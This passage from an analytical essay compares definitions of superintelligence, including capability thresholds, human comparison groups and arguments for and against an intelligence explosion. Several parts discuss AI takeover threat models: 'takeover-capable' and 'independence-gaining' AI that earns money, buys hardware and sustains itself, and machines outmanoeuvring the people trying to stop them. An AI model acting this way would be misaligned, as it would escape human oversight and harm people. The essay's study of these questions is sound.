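To tell them apart, we need to either know how their developers trained them or give them tasks they can't have practised. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is some evidence that the model generalises, but it is weaker because the model could have learned from the first Slay the Spire.

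### A formal threshold for superintelligence

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to turn these choices into exact rules. He models his scale on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use. It ranks AI systems from level 0 (fixed scripts) through level 4 (full AGI) to level 5 (superintelligence). He hasn't tested any real systems and leaves the test tasks to later work.

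At level 5, the agent has to beat groups of experts in every family of tasks. Testers give both the agent and the experts a score between 0 and 1 on each task. The *standardised margin* for a family is

m = (agent's average − experts' average) / (s / √n),

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the agent's lead, which measures how much the lead varies from task to task. The quantity s/√n is the standard error, a measure of how far the average lead could be off by chance. Chojecki suggests requiring m ≥ 2, a common statistical cut-off for ruling out luck. He calls the share of families where the agent meets this requirement its *coverage*, and asks for at least 95%. He also requires m ≥ 2 in every family, which makes the 95% redundant, and he says that he keeps it as a reminder.

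Here is how this works for three families, with invented numbers.

| Family | Tasks | Agent | Experts | Lead | s | Standard error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 100 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis | 25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 2.5 |
| Negotiation | 16 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 1.5 |

The agent's coverage is two out of three, or 67%, so it isn't a superintelligence. It fails in negotiation, even though its lead is largest there, and passes in programming, where its lead is tiny. If the testers add 20 more negotiation tasks and the averages and s stay the same, the standard error falls to 0.067 and the margin rises to 2.25. The agent then passes in all three families, although it is no better at negotiating than before.

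The margin measures how sure we can be that the agent is better than the experts, not how much better it is. With enough tasks, an agent can pass with almost any lead. If s is 0.20, an agent that scores 0.81 against the experts' 0.80 passes with 1,600 tasks. Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "greatly exceeds", but this threshold doesn't require a large lead. A writer could also require a minimum lead, say 0.10, but no agent can lead by that much on a test where experts score 0.95.

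Requiring a pass in every family creates the opposite problem, because a much better agent can fail by bad luck. Suppose there are 20 families and the agent's true lead is three standard errors in each. It has about an 84% chance of showing a measured lead of at least two standard errors in any one family, but only a 3% chance of doing so in all 20, if the errors are independent. If 19 out of 20 were enough, its chance of passing would be 15%. So the 95% threshold would make a difference if Chojecki dropped the requirement to pass every family.

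He also gives each agent ten general scores, for things like planning, memory and self-revision, and combines them with a weighted geometric mean. He intends this to penalise lopsided systems, and a zero on any score makes the total zero. But in his table of made-up results, an agent with 0.00 for self-revision gets a total of 0.40, the plain average of its scores, instead of 0.

### Whether self-improvement belongs in the definition

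To reach level 5, an agent has to beat the experts, work cheaply, make accurate forecasts, coordinate well, keep adding useful tools, and keep improving itself with little drop in returns. Chojecki measures improvement against the resources the agent uses, on a stretched scale such as the logarithm of the odds, so that gains near the top count for more.

Suppose an agent scores 50% in some family, and spending $1 million on improving itself raises this to 75%. A second million raises it to 90%. Each million triples its odds of success, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1, so it meets the requirement. If a third million raises its score to 95%, its odds are 19:1, short of the 27:1 that tripling would give, so its improvement is slowing down. Chojecki allows a slight slowdown in up to a fifth of the families. If there are only three families, none may slow down, so this agent could fail the requirement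 even if the experts only score 70%.

Self-improvement doesn't seem to belong in a definition of capability. Suppose the owner of a level 5 system makes a copy and turns off the copy's ability to change itself. On the first day the copy gives the same answers as the original and could outwit the same people, but it isn't a superintelligence by a definition that requires self-improvement. Self-improvement still matters, because a system that keeps improving will soon be able to do things it can't do today, and Good's intelligence explosion depends on that.

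The requirement also depends on whether the agent's owner gives it a budget. A writer who cares about self-improvement could include AI research among the tasks. The definition would then cover the ability to design better systems, whether or not anyone uses that ability, and testers could report the actual rate of improvement separately.

Including self-improvement also makes one of Chojecki's results look stronger than it is. He proves that a level 3 system, which he calls "baby AGI", reaches level 5 in finite time under certain assumptions. These include that each of the ten scores, and each margin over the experts, rises at some minimum rate whenever it is below its threshold. If we replace "superintelligence" with its definition, most of the theorem reduces to the claim that a system will pass on every measure if it keeps improving on each one until it passes.

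The theorem also assumes that the system's rate of self-improvement keeps rising. It can't rise forever, because the combined score can't exceed 1. A system at 0.6 that gained at least 0.01 for every million dollars would reach 1 within $40 million. Chojecki could fix this by making the assumption only until the system reaches level 5, which is all the theorem needs. But people who doubt that baby AGI would turn into superintelligence doubt that real systems would keep improving like this, and the theorem gives them no reason to think otherwise.

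### What happens when a system crosses a threshold

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%. Between the two results, in June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

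Models solved ARC-AGI-3 even faster. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading system scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, Astra scored 62.7% without the custom adapter and achieved a near-perfect score with it. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed four newer models above 97%, including GPT-6.2 at 100%.

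ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not call Astra an AGI. This was consistent with its statement at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. ARC Prize says its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world. A threshold can settle an argument only if both sides agree beforehand that reaching it would be enough.

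Even so, these results settled whether AI systems would go on needing more actions than people to learn a new game. ARC Prize had expected that they would, but Astra needed fewer on almost every level. The great strength of capability definitions is that once a machine has done the specified tasks, nobody can reasonably say that such a machine is impossible in any of the three senses, however good their arguments seemed before.

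The weakness of a capability threshold is that its tasks may not measure what people meant by "intelligence". Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3, but in Partly's test it could name the exact variant of only 4 cars in every 20. One person could call this a gap in its intelligence, while another could say it only lacks the right information, as a brilliant physicist would in a garage. Neither score can settle this disagreement, because it is about whether "intelligence" includes this kind of knowledge.

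The usual reply is that testers can widen their tests and keep them secret. ARC Prize is already considering how its next tests could cover self-improvement and open-ended innovation. If the questions are secret, developers can't train a system on them, though they can still train it on similar ones.

Testing a secret, random sample of tasks can support a much stronger conclusion than testing a fixed list. Suppose people agree on 10,000 tasks that matter, and testers secretly draw 100 of them at random after the developers have finished training. A system that could do only 97% of the 10,000 would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 100. If a system does pass them all, we can be fairly confident that it can do more than 97% of the full list, including thousands of tasks that nobody tested. For this conclusion, it matters little whether the system generalises or has a separate program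 for each task.

However, results on the 10,000 tasks don't show how a system would do on other tasks, and people who disagree about what superintelligence means will probably disagree about which tasks to include. Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check. Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and a system can't be graded fairly on a question if the answer key is wrong.

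## Choosing which humans to compare with

ARC Prize compared AI models with ordinary human testers, while Chojecki requires an agent to beat groups of experts. A machine could beat the testers and lose to the experts, so "better than humans" has no definite meaning unless we specify which humans. The usual comparison groups, from weakest to strongest, are the median person, the best person in each field, teams of experts, and all of humanity working together.

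### The median person

Most writers who use the median person as their standard are defining AGI, not superintelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and giving both the same instructions and tools. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult".

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out an ordered series of comparisons with humans.

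| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans |

A general system's level is the standard it meets on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system at level 5 is an artificial superintelligence.

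For levels 2 to 4, Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes level 2 much harder than it sounds. To reach it in reading Icelandic, a machine would have to match the median reader of Icelandic, who reads it well, rather than the median adult, who can't read it. A machine that matched the median practitioner in law, radiology, accounting and fifty languages would still be rated only "Competent", the name for level 2, though nobody alive has that range.

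Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two reasons to distrust the phrase "human level". People differ enormously at any given task, and intelligence has many dimensions, so an AI could be far above people on some and below them on others. Percentiles address the first problem but not the second, because an AI with uneven abilities ranks at a different percentile on each task.

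### The best person, and the mouse

Level 5 is a big step up from level 4. If ten million people can program, a machine at the 99th percentile could still be worse than 100,000 of them. Level 5 is also harder to test, because the testers have to find the best programmer. A random sample of 1,000 programmers would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that person, so in practice testers would have to rely on record holders and prize winners.

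Level 5 is very easy to reach on tasks that no human can do. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might communicate with animals or decode thoughts from brain signals. They are right that anything able to do such tasks would by definition outperform all humans, but the same is true of a cheap bat detector, which picks up sounds too high for any human to hear.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, compares machines with people on a single scale of intelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is far above human level. He suggests, roughly, that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

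Chalmers acknowledges assuming that there is a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, and that someone might deny this. His definition of AI++ also requires the gaps between those values to be meaningful. Suppose a mouse scores 1, the best human 100 and a machine 500. If we compare scores by subtraction, the machine is AI++, because it is 400 points above the human, who is only 99 above the mouse. If we compare them by ratio, it isn't, because the machine scores only 5 times as much as the human, who scores 100 times as much as the mouse.

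The comparison with a mouse conveys something that scores leave out, because a mouse can't follow people's plans at all. No number of mice could design even a simple machine. Chalmers mentions only the most intelligent human, but if AI++ is above us in the same way, no number of people could match it either. The analogy is weakest here, though, because people, unlike mice, can combine their work through speech and writing.

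Chalmers also assumes that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence. On that assumption, a copy of an average person's mind running a million times faster wouldn't be AI+, even though it would get through a century of thinking in about 53 minutes.

### Expert teams and the moving baseline

Genewein and colleagues include speed when they compare AI with humans. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a group of the ideal size. They chose such a high standard partly because a single ASI might consist of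 millions of copies working in parallel, and they wanted to avoid separating individuals from collectives.

Genewein and colleagues say that, at a minimum, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level humans who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. They compare the size of this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also do the same tasks faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". With 20,000 experts and a factor of 10, it would have one year to outperform 200,000 person-years of work.

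The definition specifies the year 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so the human standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task. No machine could ever count as superhuman if this were allowed. Genewein and colleagues rule it out by choosing a group with too little time and technology to build an ASI. History gives them some support. Thousands of AI researchers worked through the 2010s with improving computers, and by 2020 they had got as far as GPT-3.

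Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and think the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they might prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. But if people could use AI tools in chess, Stockfish would lose its level 5 rating, because a person with a laptop can run Stockfish too. Chojecki's rules have a similar problem because they let testers use the best existing automated system in place of the experts. An exact copy of a superintelligence would then fail, because it can't beat the original.

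Fixing the year of the humans' technology keeps the definition stable, but makes it less relevant to the present as time passes. By 2040, a machine might beat any team using 2010 technology and still lose to an ordinary company using 2040 tools. The test also can't be run as written, because nobody can assemble experts who have only 2010 technology. Testers could instead use problems that large fields worked on during the 2010s, but the machine may already have had access to the answers.

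Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This avoids choosing a year. They rejected it because it sets a higher bar, which could be much higher if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the superhuman range. They also rejected it because it encourages the mistake of thinking that people would no longer matter. Even if people could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

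### All of humanity, and every mixture of people

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI and superintelligence, describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans can". If one kind of feat were enough, we would already have superintelligence, since a laptop can do 100 billion sums a second, over ten times as many as eight billion people could do at one sum each per second. The essay clearly means something broader, since its "bare baseline" is a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. It also says that we cannot, by definition, predict a superintelligence. That is only partly right, since a beginner can't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish but can safely predict that it will win.

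*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) formalizes the comparison with groups by modeling an economy in which people and AI systems form firms. Each worker has a score for each skill and one for coordination, which is how well they work with others. A group's profile is the average of its members' scores. The *convex hull* of human capabilities is the set of all averages that people could produce. In this model, an AI is superintelligent if it *dominates* this set, meaning it beats every mixture of people on every score. If its profile lies inside the set, it is a "minimal AGI".

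In their example there are two skills and three types of worker.

| Worker | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, which penalises weakness in either. A coder alone has L = 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 for each skill, so L = 5. In a firm of m workers with average coordination c, each worker produces

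L · e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(c − 1).

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the loss from working in a larger group. If c is below 1, this loss eventually outweighs the gain and output per worker falls, but if c is above 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm gets.

A machine that scored 4 for coding, 4 for writing and 0.75 for coordination would have a competence of 4, more than double that of any person working alone. But six copies of it would produce about 11.0 units each, compared with about 13.8 each for a team of three coders and three writers. A machine can therefore be better than every individual at the whole job while copies of it produce less than a human team of the same size.

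A better machine, with scores of 6, 6 and 0.9, would produce about 23.5 units per copy in a firm of 16 or 17, far more than any mixture of these people can. It still isn't superintelligent under this definition, because a coder is better at coding. An average can't exceed the highest score that goes into it, so a machine dominates every mixture if and only if it beats the highest individual score in each category. Here it would have to score above 9 for coding, 9 for writing and 0.97 for coordination. The definition therefore compares the machine with the best person in each field, counting coordination as a field, although it sounds like a comparison with all of humanity.

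In the example, Imas and colleagues require slightly more than dominating every mixture of people. An ASI's coordination score must also exceed 1, the point at which larger firms are always more productive. A machine with scores of 12, 12 and 0.98 therefore doesn't qualify, even though it dominates every mixture of people, but it would if its coordination score were 1.05.

The machine that qualifies still doesn't make everyone in the example unemployable. In the smaller of the two markets, all twelve coders and writers keep their jobs because their wages fall far enough that they are still worth hiring, from 4.15 before AI to about 0.27. They could get 0.25 by not working for a firm. The two coordinators lose their jobs. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes a machine around the threshold, not a much better one. But the example shows that people can be worse at everything and still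 be useful, so a machine could meet this definition long before it met the one for "human obsolescence".

### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

Raemon, who writes on LessWrong, thinks one word can't cover all of this. People will want to discuss many systems that are somewhat general and somewhat superintelligent, and they will call them superintelligences whatever anybody else prefers. Raemon advises anyone who wants to protect a more specific concept to give it a clunky name that people won't want to use in casual conversation. Raemon proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that is overwhelmingly superhuman compared to *humanity* and could outthink all of us strategically.

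One reader asked why people were so quick to give up on the plain word "superintelligence", since until recently nobody had used it for systems that beat most people at some tasks. By that standard, Deep Blue would count, and perhaps a calculator would too. Someone replied that the traditional definition covers anything smarter than any human, and that people could probably build such a machine without everyone dying. They saw greater danger in a machine overwhelmingly smarter than all of humanity, or a lesser one that takes people by surprise and manoeuvres until it becomes that smart.

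The best objection was that whether an AI overwhelms us depends on our defences as well as its intelligence. An AI that isn't superintelligent could overwhelm a badly defended world, so "overwhelmingly" is an odd way to describe how intelligent something is. Raemon first called this more an advantage than a flaw, because people can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building AI above a certain level or by making civilisation more robust. The critic replied that anyone choosing between those measures needs to know which problem they have. Raemon then partly retreated and said the term meant a system so intelligent that humanity would have to change by a similar degree to keep up.

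The critic seems right. If "overwhelming" describes the contest, a government could turn an overwhelming superintelligence into an ordinary one by fixing its own computer security, without changing the machine. "Overwhelming" would then be defined by outcome, and would depend on circumstances just as Hoel's no-win games do. Raemon's later explanation is about the machine itself, but that makes the word "overwhelming" misleading.

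The critic's own term was "galaxy-brained superintelligence", for AI so capable that trying to control it is basically hopeless. The critic admitted the name is silly and mentioned Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" as an alternative. Another commenter proposed "takeover-capable AI", and pointed out that individual people have taken over large parts of the world while being smarter than those around them only in limited ways. This term also refers to an outcome, but explicitly. A third suggestion was "independence-gaining" AI, which could earn money, buy hardware and keep itself running without further help from people. Its author conceded that the intelligence such a system needs depends on the equipment it can access.

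Raemon also worried about moderate superintelligences that aren't threatening alone but that people run in huge numbers. A commenter thought that the better the copies can coordinate, the more sense it makes to treat them as one system and compare it with the share of human intelligence that people can coordinate, which is much less than the total.

### One machine, many verdicts

Suppose we score a machine's abilities on a scale where a typical expert gets 50 and the best person in a field gets 80. The machine scores 95 in both mathematics and programming, but only 50 in persuasion and 20 in physical work. The best all-round person averages 70, whether or not we count physical work, and a mouse scores about 0.

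| Definition | Is it superintelligent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No | It doesn't surpass the cleverest people at persuasion |
| Bostrom (2014) | Yes against the average person, no against the best | "Humans" could mean either |
| Chalmers, AI++ | No | It is only AI+ if physical work is left out (an average of 80), and not even that if it counts (65) |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Perhaps | It beats everyone in two of the three non-physical fields |
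| Chojecki | No | It has no lead over experts in persuasion |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | No | Expert teams beat it at persuasion and physical work |
| "Human obsolescence" | No | People could help it with both |
| Imas and colleagues | No | Some people beat it at persuasion and physical work |
| "Overwhelming superintelligence" | Depends | It might overwhelm a world with poor computer security |

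I wrote "perhaps" because Morris and colleagues require a system to reach a level on "most" tasks, and two fields out of three is most of them. But they also expect a real benchmark to require "a very high percentage" of tasks, and two-thirds is not that high. The machine isn't a minimal AGI under the definitions of Imas and colleagues either, because no person scores as high as 95 in mathematics, so its profile lies outside the human range. It easily counts as an AGI for Genewein and colleagues, though, since it beats the median person in every cognitive field.

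Everyone could agree on the machine's four scores and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent. For many purposes the scores are more useful than the label. A bank worried about hacking should look at the 95 for programming, and the 20 for physical work should not reassure it.

### "Greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest"

Vague terms do no harm when the cases under discussion are far from the border, and Genewein and colleagues defend their loose definitions this way. They treat intelligence as a continuum and want to study how AI might get from AGI to ASI, so they only need the two to be far apart. They note that a system at expert level across the board, but not above it, would fall in between, and they leave that case unnamed because they don't need a name for it.

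The machine in the table is a borderline case, so whether it counts as superintelligent depends on how the definition's vague words are read. "Greatly" could mean a lead of ten points or the gap between a person and a mouse. "Virtually all" limits how many exceptions there can be but not which ones. If a machine leads in 95% of 1,000 domains, the other 50 might be minor crafts, or they might include every kind of persuasion. That difference would matter to someone worried about manipulation.

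"Of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts, or when. Genewein and colleagues mention that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". But people's interests change, partly in response to machines. Mental arithmetic, for example, was a valuable skill before calculators. If people stop caring about the things a machine does badly, it could come to qualify as superintelligent without improving.

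Vagueness does the most damage when a speaker changes the standard partway through an argument. Consider this one:

1. AI systems already beat experts at mathematics and programming, so superintelligence is nearly here.
2. A superintelligence could outmanoeuvre all of humanity.
3. So something that could outmanoeuvre all of humanity is nearly here.

Each premise is reasonable in its own sense of the word. The first compares the machine with individual experts in two fields, and the second compares it with everyone, in everything that matters in a conflict. Because the comparisons differ, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

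Sceptics can make the opposite switch. One might argue that no machine will outperform all of humanity working together, conclude that superintelligence is a fantasy, and then dismiss a warning about machines that are merely better than every individual expert. But people have never worked together on that scale, so to do a great deal of harm, a machine would only have to beat the people trying to stop it.

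## Arguing about possibility once the definition is fixed

Once a writer says which humans a machine is to be compared with, and keeps to that choice, people can use evidence to argue about whether a machine could exceed them. Chalmers's published paper does this by defining AI (human level), AI+ (above every human) and AI++ (superintelligence), and it gives reasons for its premises. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that in a talk Chalmers refused to define these terms and gave no reasons for his premises.

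### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers's argument has three premises.

1. Someone will build AI.
2. AI will soon lead to AI+.
3. AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

Together the steps imply that superintelligence will arrive. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He doesn't define a defeater as anything that prevents superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion almost true by definition.

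For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain appears to be a machine, meaning a system whose parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Some critics think the brain does things no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can follow. Chalmers replies that engineers could build a machine that uses those processes too. Others say a simulated brain might not really understand anything, so he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. The objection he takes most seriously is that a non-physical mind might influence the brain. He thinks there is little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

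He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. This argument is weaker than it looks, because even if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, the people asking the question would be living on that planet.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation isn't either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. But machine learning, which companies use to build today's leading systems, is extendible. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months, which is the kind of progress Chalmers's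 premise would lead us to expect. This doesn't show that the method will produce machines that surpass the best people in every field. To reject premise 2 outright, though, someone would have to think that people are already near the ceiling of intelligence, or that our ability to create it happens to stop at about our own level.

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. It depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, and superintelligence means 100 times the intelligence of the first machine. Then 49 generations are enough, since 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107.

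Chalmers himself describes how this could fail. Perhaps a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. If the gains shrink more slowly, with each equal to 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), there is no ceiling, but reaching 100 times the starting level takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. At one generation a second, that is more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Diminishing returns of this kind would block this route to AI++, but every machine in these sequences would still be more intelligent than any human, because the first one was already AI+.

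The argument therefore supports different senses of "possible" for different levels of intelligence. Brains show that the laws of nature permit human-level intelligence, and there is no obvious reason they would forbid building it artificially. Extendible methods are a fairly good reason to think AI+ is practically possible, given enough time. AI++ may well be physically possible too, but Chalmers's argument for it depends on the proportionality thesis, for which he has much less evidence.

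### How much room there is above people

Kaj Sotala used research on human experts to look for a limit on intelligence. His review, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first drafted in 2016, describes expertise as a store of mental patterns that people build through practice and feedback. Experts use these patterns to recognise familiar situations and to imagine how unfamiliar ones might develop.

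People's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is limited. One professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less expert forecasters named only two factors and couldn't simulate anything. A machine might handle thousands of factors, and pursue several lines of research at once without losing track of the main question.

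Small improvements in forecasting can bring large gains. In a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, the best amateurs, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Some spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so they probably weren't considering vastly more factors than everyone else.

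Sotala also points out that human intelligence is limited by constraints such as the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals. It would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level those constraints allow. Within the human range, it seems to remain useful. In a long study of exceptionally able young people, 32% of the top quarter later earned doctorates and 3% got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 20% and 0.4% of the bottom quarter. But universities award tenure to whoever is ahead of the other candidates, so a small advantage in ability could produce a large difference in careers.

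This is good evidence that biology, rather than physics, limits human ability, so it supports the claim that systems well above us are physically possible. Sotala's most dramatic conclusion is that an AI could plausibly become a dominant power within days or weeks, but he bases this mainly on finding no reason why it would have to take longer. That makes it possible only in the sense that nobody has ruled it out, which is weaker than showing that it could be done.

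### Copies, speed and a hundred thousand person-years

Genewein and colleagues list advantages that digital machines have over brains. Machines can read and write faster, think faster, and hold more in working memory. They can also move to better hardware, copy themselves together with everything they remember, and share what they learn directly. A surgeon can't give a student her memory of 5,000 operations, but a machine could start with a copy of such memories. All these advantages grow as computing power increases.

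Existing software already has most of these advantages to some degree, so they are practically possible. But they come from being digital, and even a pocket calculator is digital, so they make superintelligence practically possible only if someone first builds a system good enough to be worth copying. Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies of a model doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, although the copies might achieve more as an organisation.

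This standard for superintelligence requires a machine to outdo ten years' work by a large group of experts in about one year. For 10,000 experts, that is 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 person-years of work. If each copy of the machine is as good as one expert, then to do that much work in one year, the number of copies multiplied by their speed relative to an expert must be at least 100,000.

This isn't enough if some steps have to wait for others. A thousand people could read a detective novel in about a minute by taking a few lines each, but none of them would know who committed the crime. Suppose the longest chain of dependent steps in the project took the experts eight of their ten years.

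| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Person-years of work per year | Minimum time for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 9.6 months |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 29 days |

A million copies working at human speed would have ten times the capacity the project needs, but they would still finish at least seven years late. To meet the deadline, they would have to think at least eight times as fast as people. They would also need some spare capacity, because some would be idle while waiting for others.

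Thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait for physical processes. If two of the eight years were spent waiting for trees to grow, no machine following the same plan could finish in less than two years. To finish sooner, it would need a plan with less waiting, and finding one might take better ideas than the experts had.

Copies may also be less useful than the same number of people because they share blind spots, but they waste less time. Sotala notes that forecasters did better in teams, even though each of them had to read much of the same material separately. Copies could read it once and share it.

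If a machine could outdo the experts like this on virtually every task, it would be a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' definition, even if no single copy was cleverer than a human expert. By Chalmers's definition, none of the copies would even be AI+, because he doesn't count speed as intelligence. So someone could show that one kind of superintelligence is practically possible without settling whether the other is.

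### Doubts about speed

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the best-developed philosophical case against a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate for a long period, until they are far more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He compares them to a 1960 forecast, based on population growth at the time, that the human population would become infinite by 2026.

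He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down. One is that researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Another is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the computation is only ten times faster. Chips also face physical constraints, since the transistors in the best ones are already only about ten atoms wide.

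Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers says that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, because many people more intelligent than Turing may have been much worse at designing computers.

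These are strong objections to assuming an explosion, but they don't show that growth must be slow. According to figures Thorstad cites, the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. At one doubling every two years, that is about 21 doublings, each needing roughly 14% more research than the last. Suppose machines do all the research, and the first doubling takes two years. If each doubling also doubles the amount of research the machines do, the first ten take less than 5 years. If it raises their research by 14%, the ten take 20 years, and if it doesn't raise it at all, they take about 39. The disagreement is therefore about whether machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder. This calculation leaves out factories, energy supplies and the size of atoms, any of which could slow or stop the process.

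Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought co-wrote *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to the sceptics. It develops a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur, and argues that evidence from machine learning makes such growth plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, concluding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

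Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance in each field improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

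Whether growth looks slow here depends partly on the scale. An extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so if the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Chalmers similarly concedes that an argument for an explosion on one scale will probably fail on a logarithmic version of it. Thorstad asks for a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. But anyone who uses this measure still has to show that multiplying a machine's odds at chess, or at anything else, makes it proportionately better at designing machines.

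Thorstad's arguments don't show that superintelligence is impossible, and he doesn't claim they do. He says that even a rapid rise to superintelligence remains physically possible, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He calculates that at 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That is much slower than an intelligence explosion, but the resulting machine would be just as superintelligent as one that reached the same level in a week. Doubts about speed give reason to doubt that superintelligence is practically possible only if growth would stop before machines become superintelligent, or would need more money and effort than anyone will ever spend.

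### What the limits rule out

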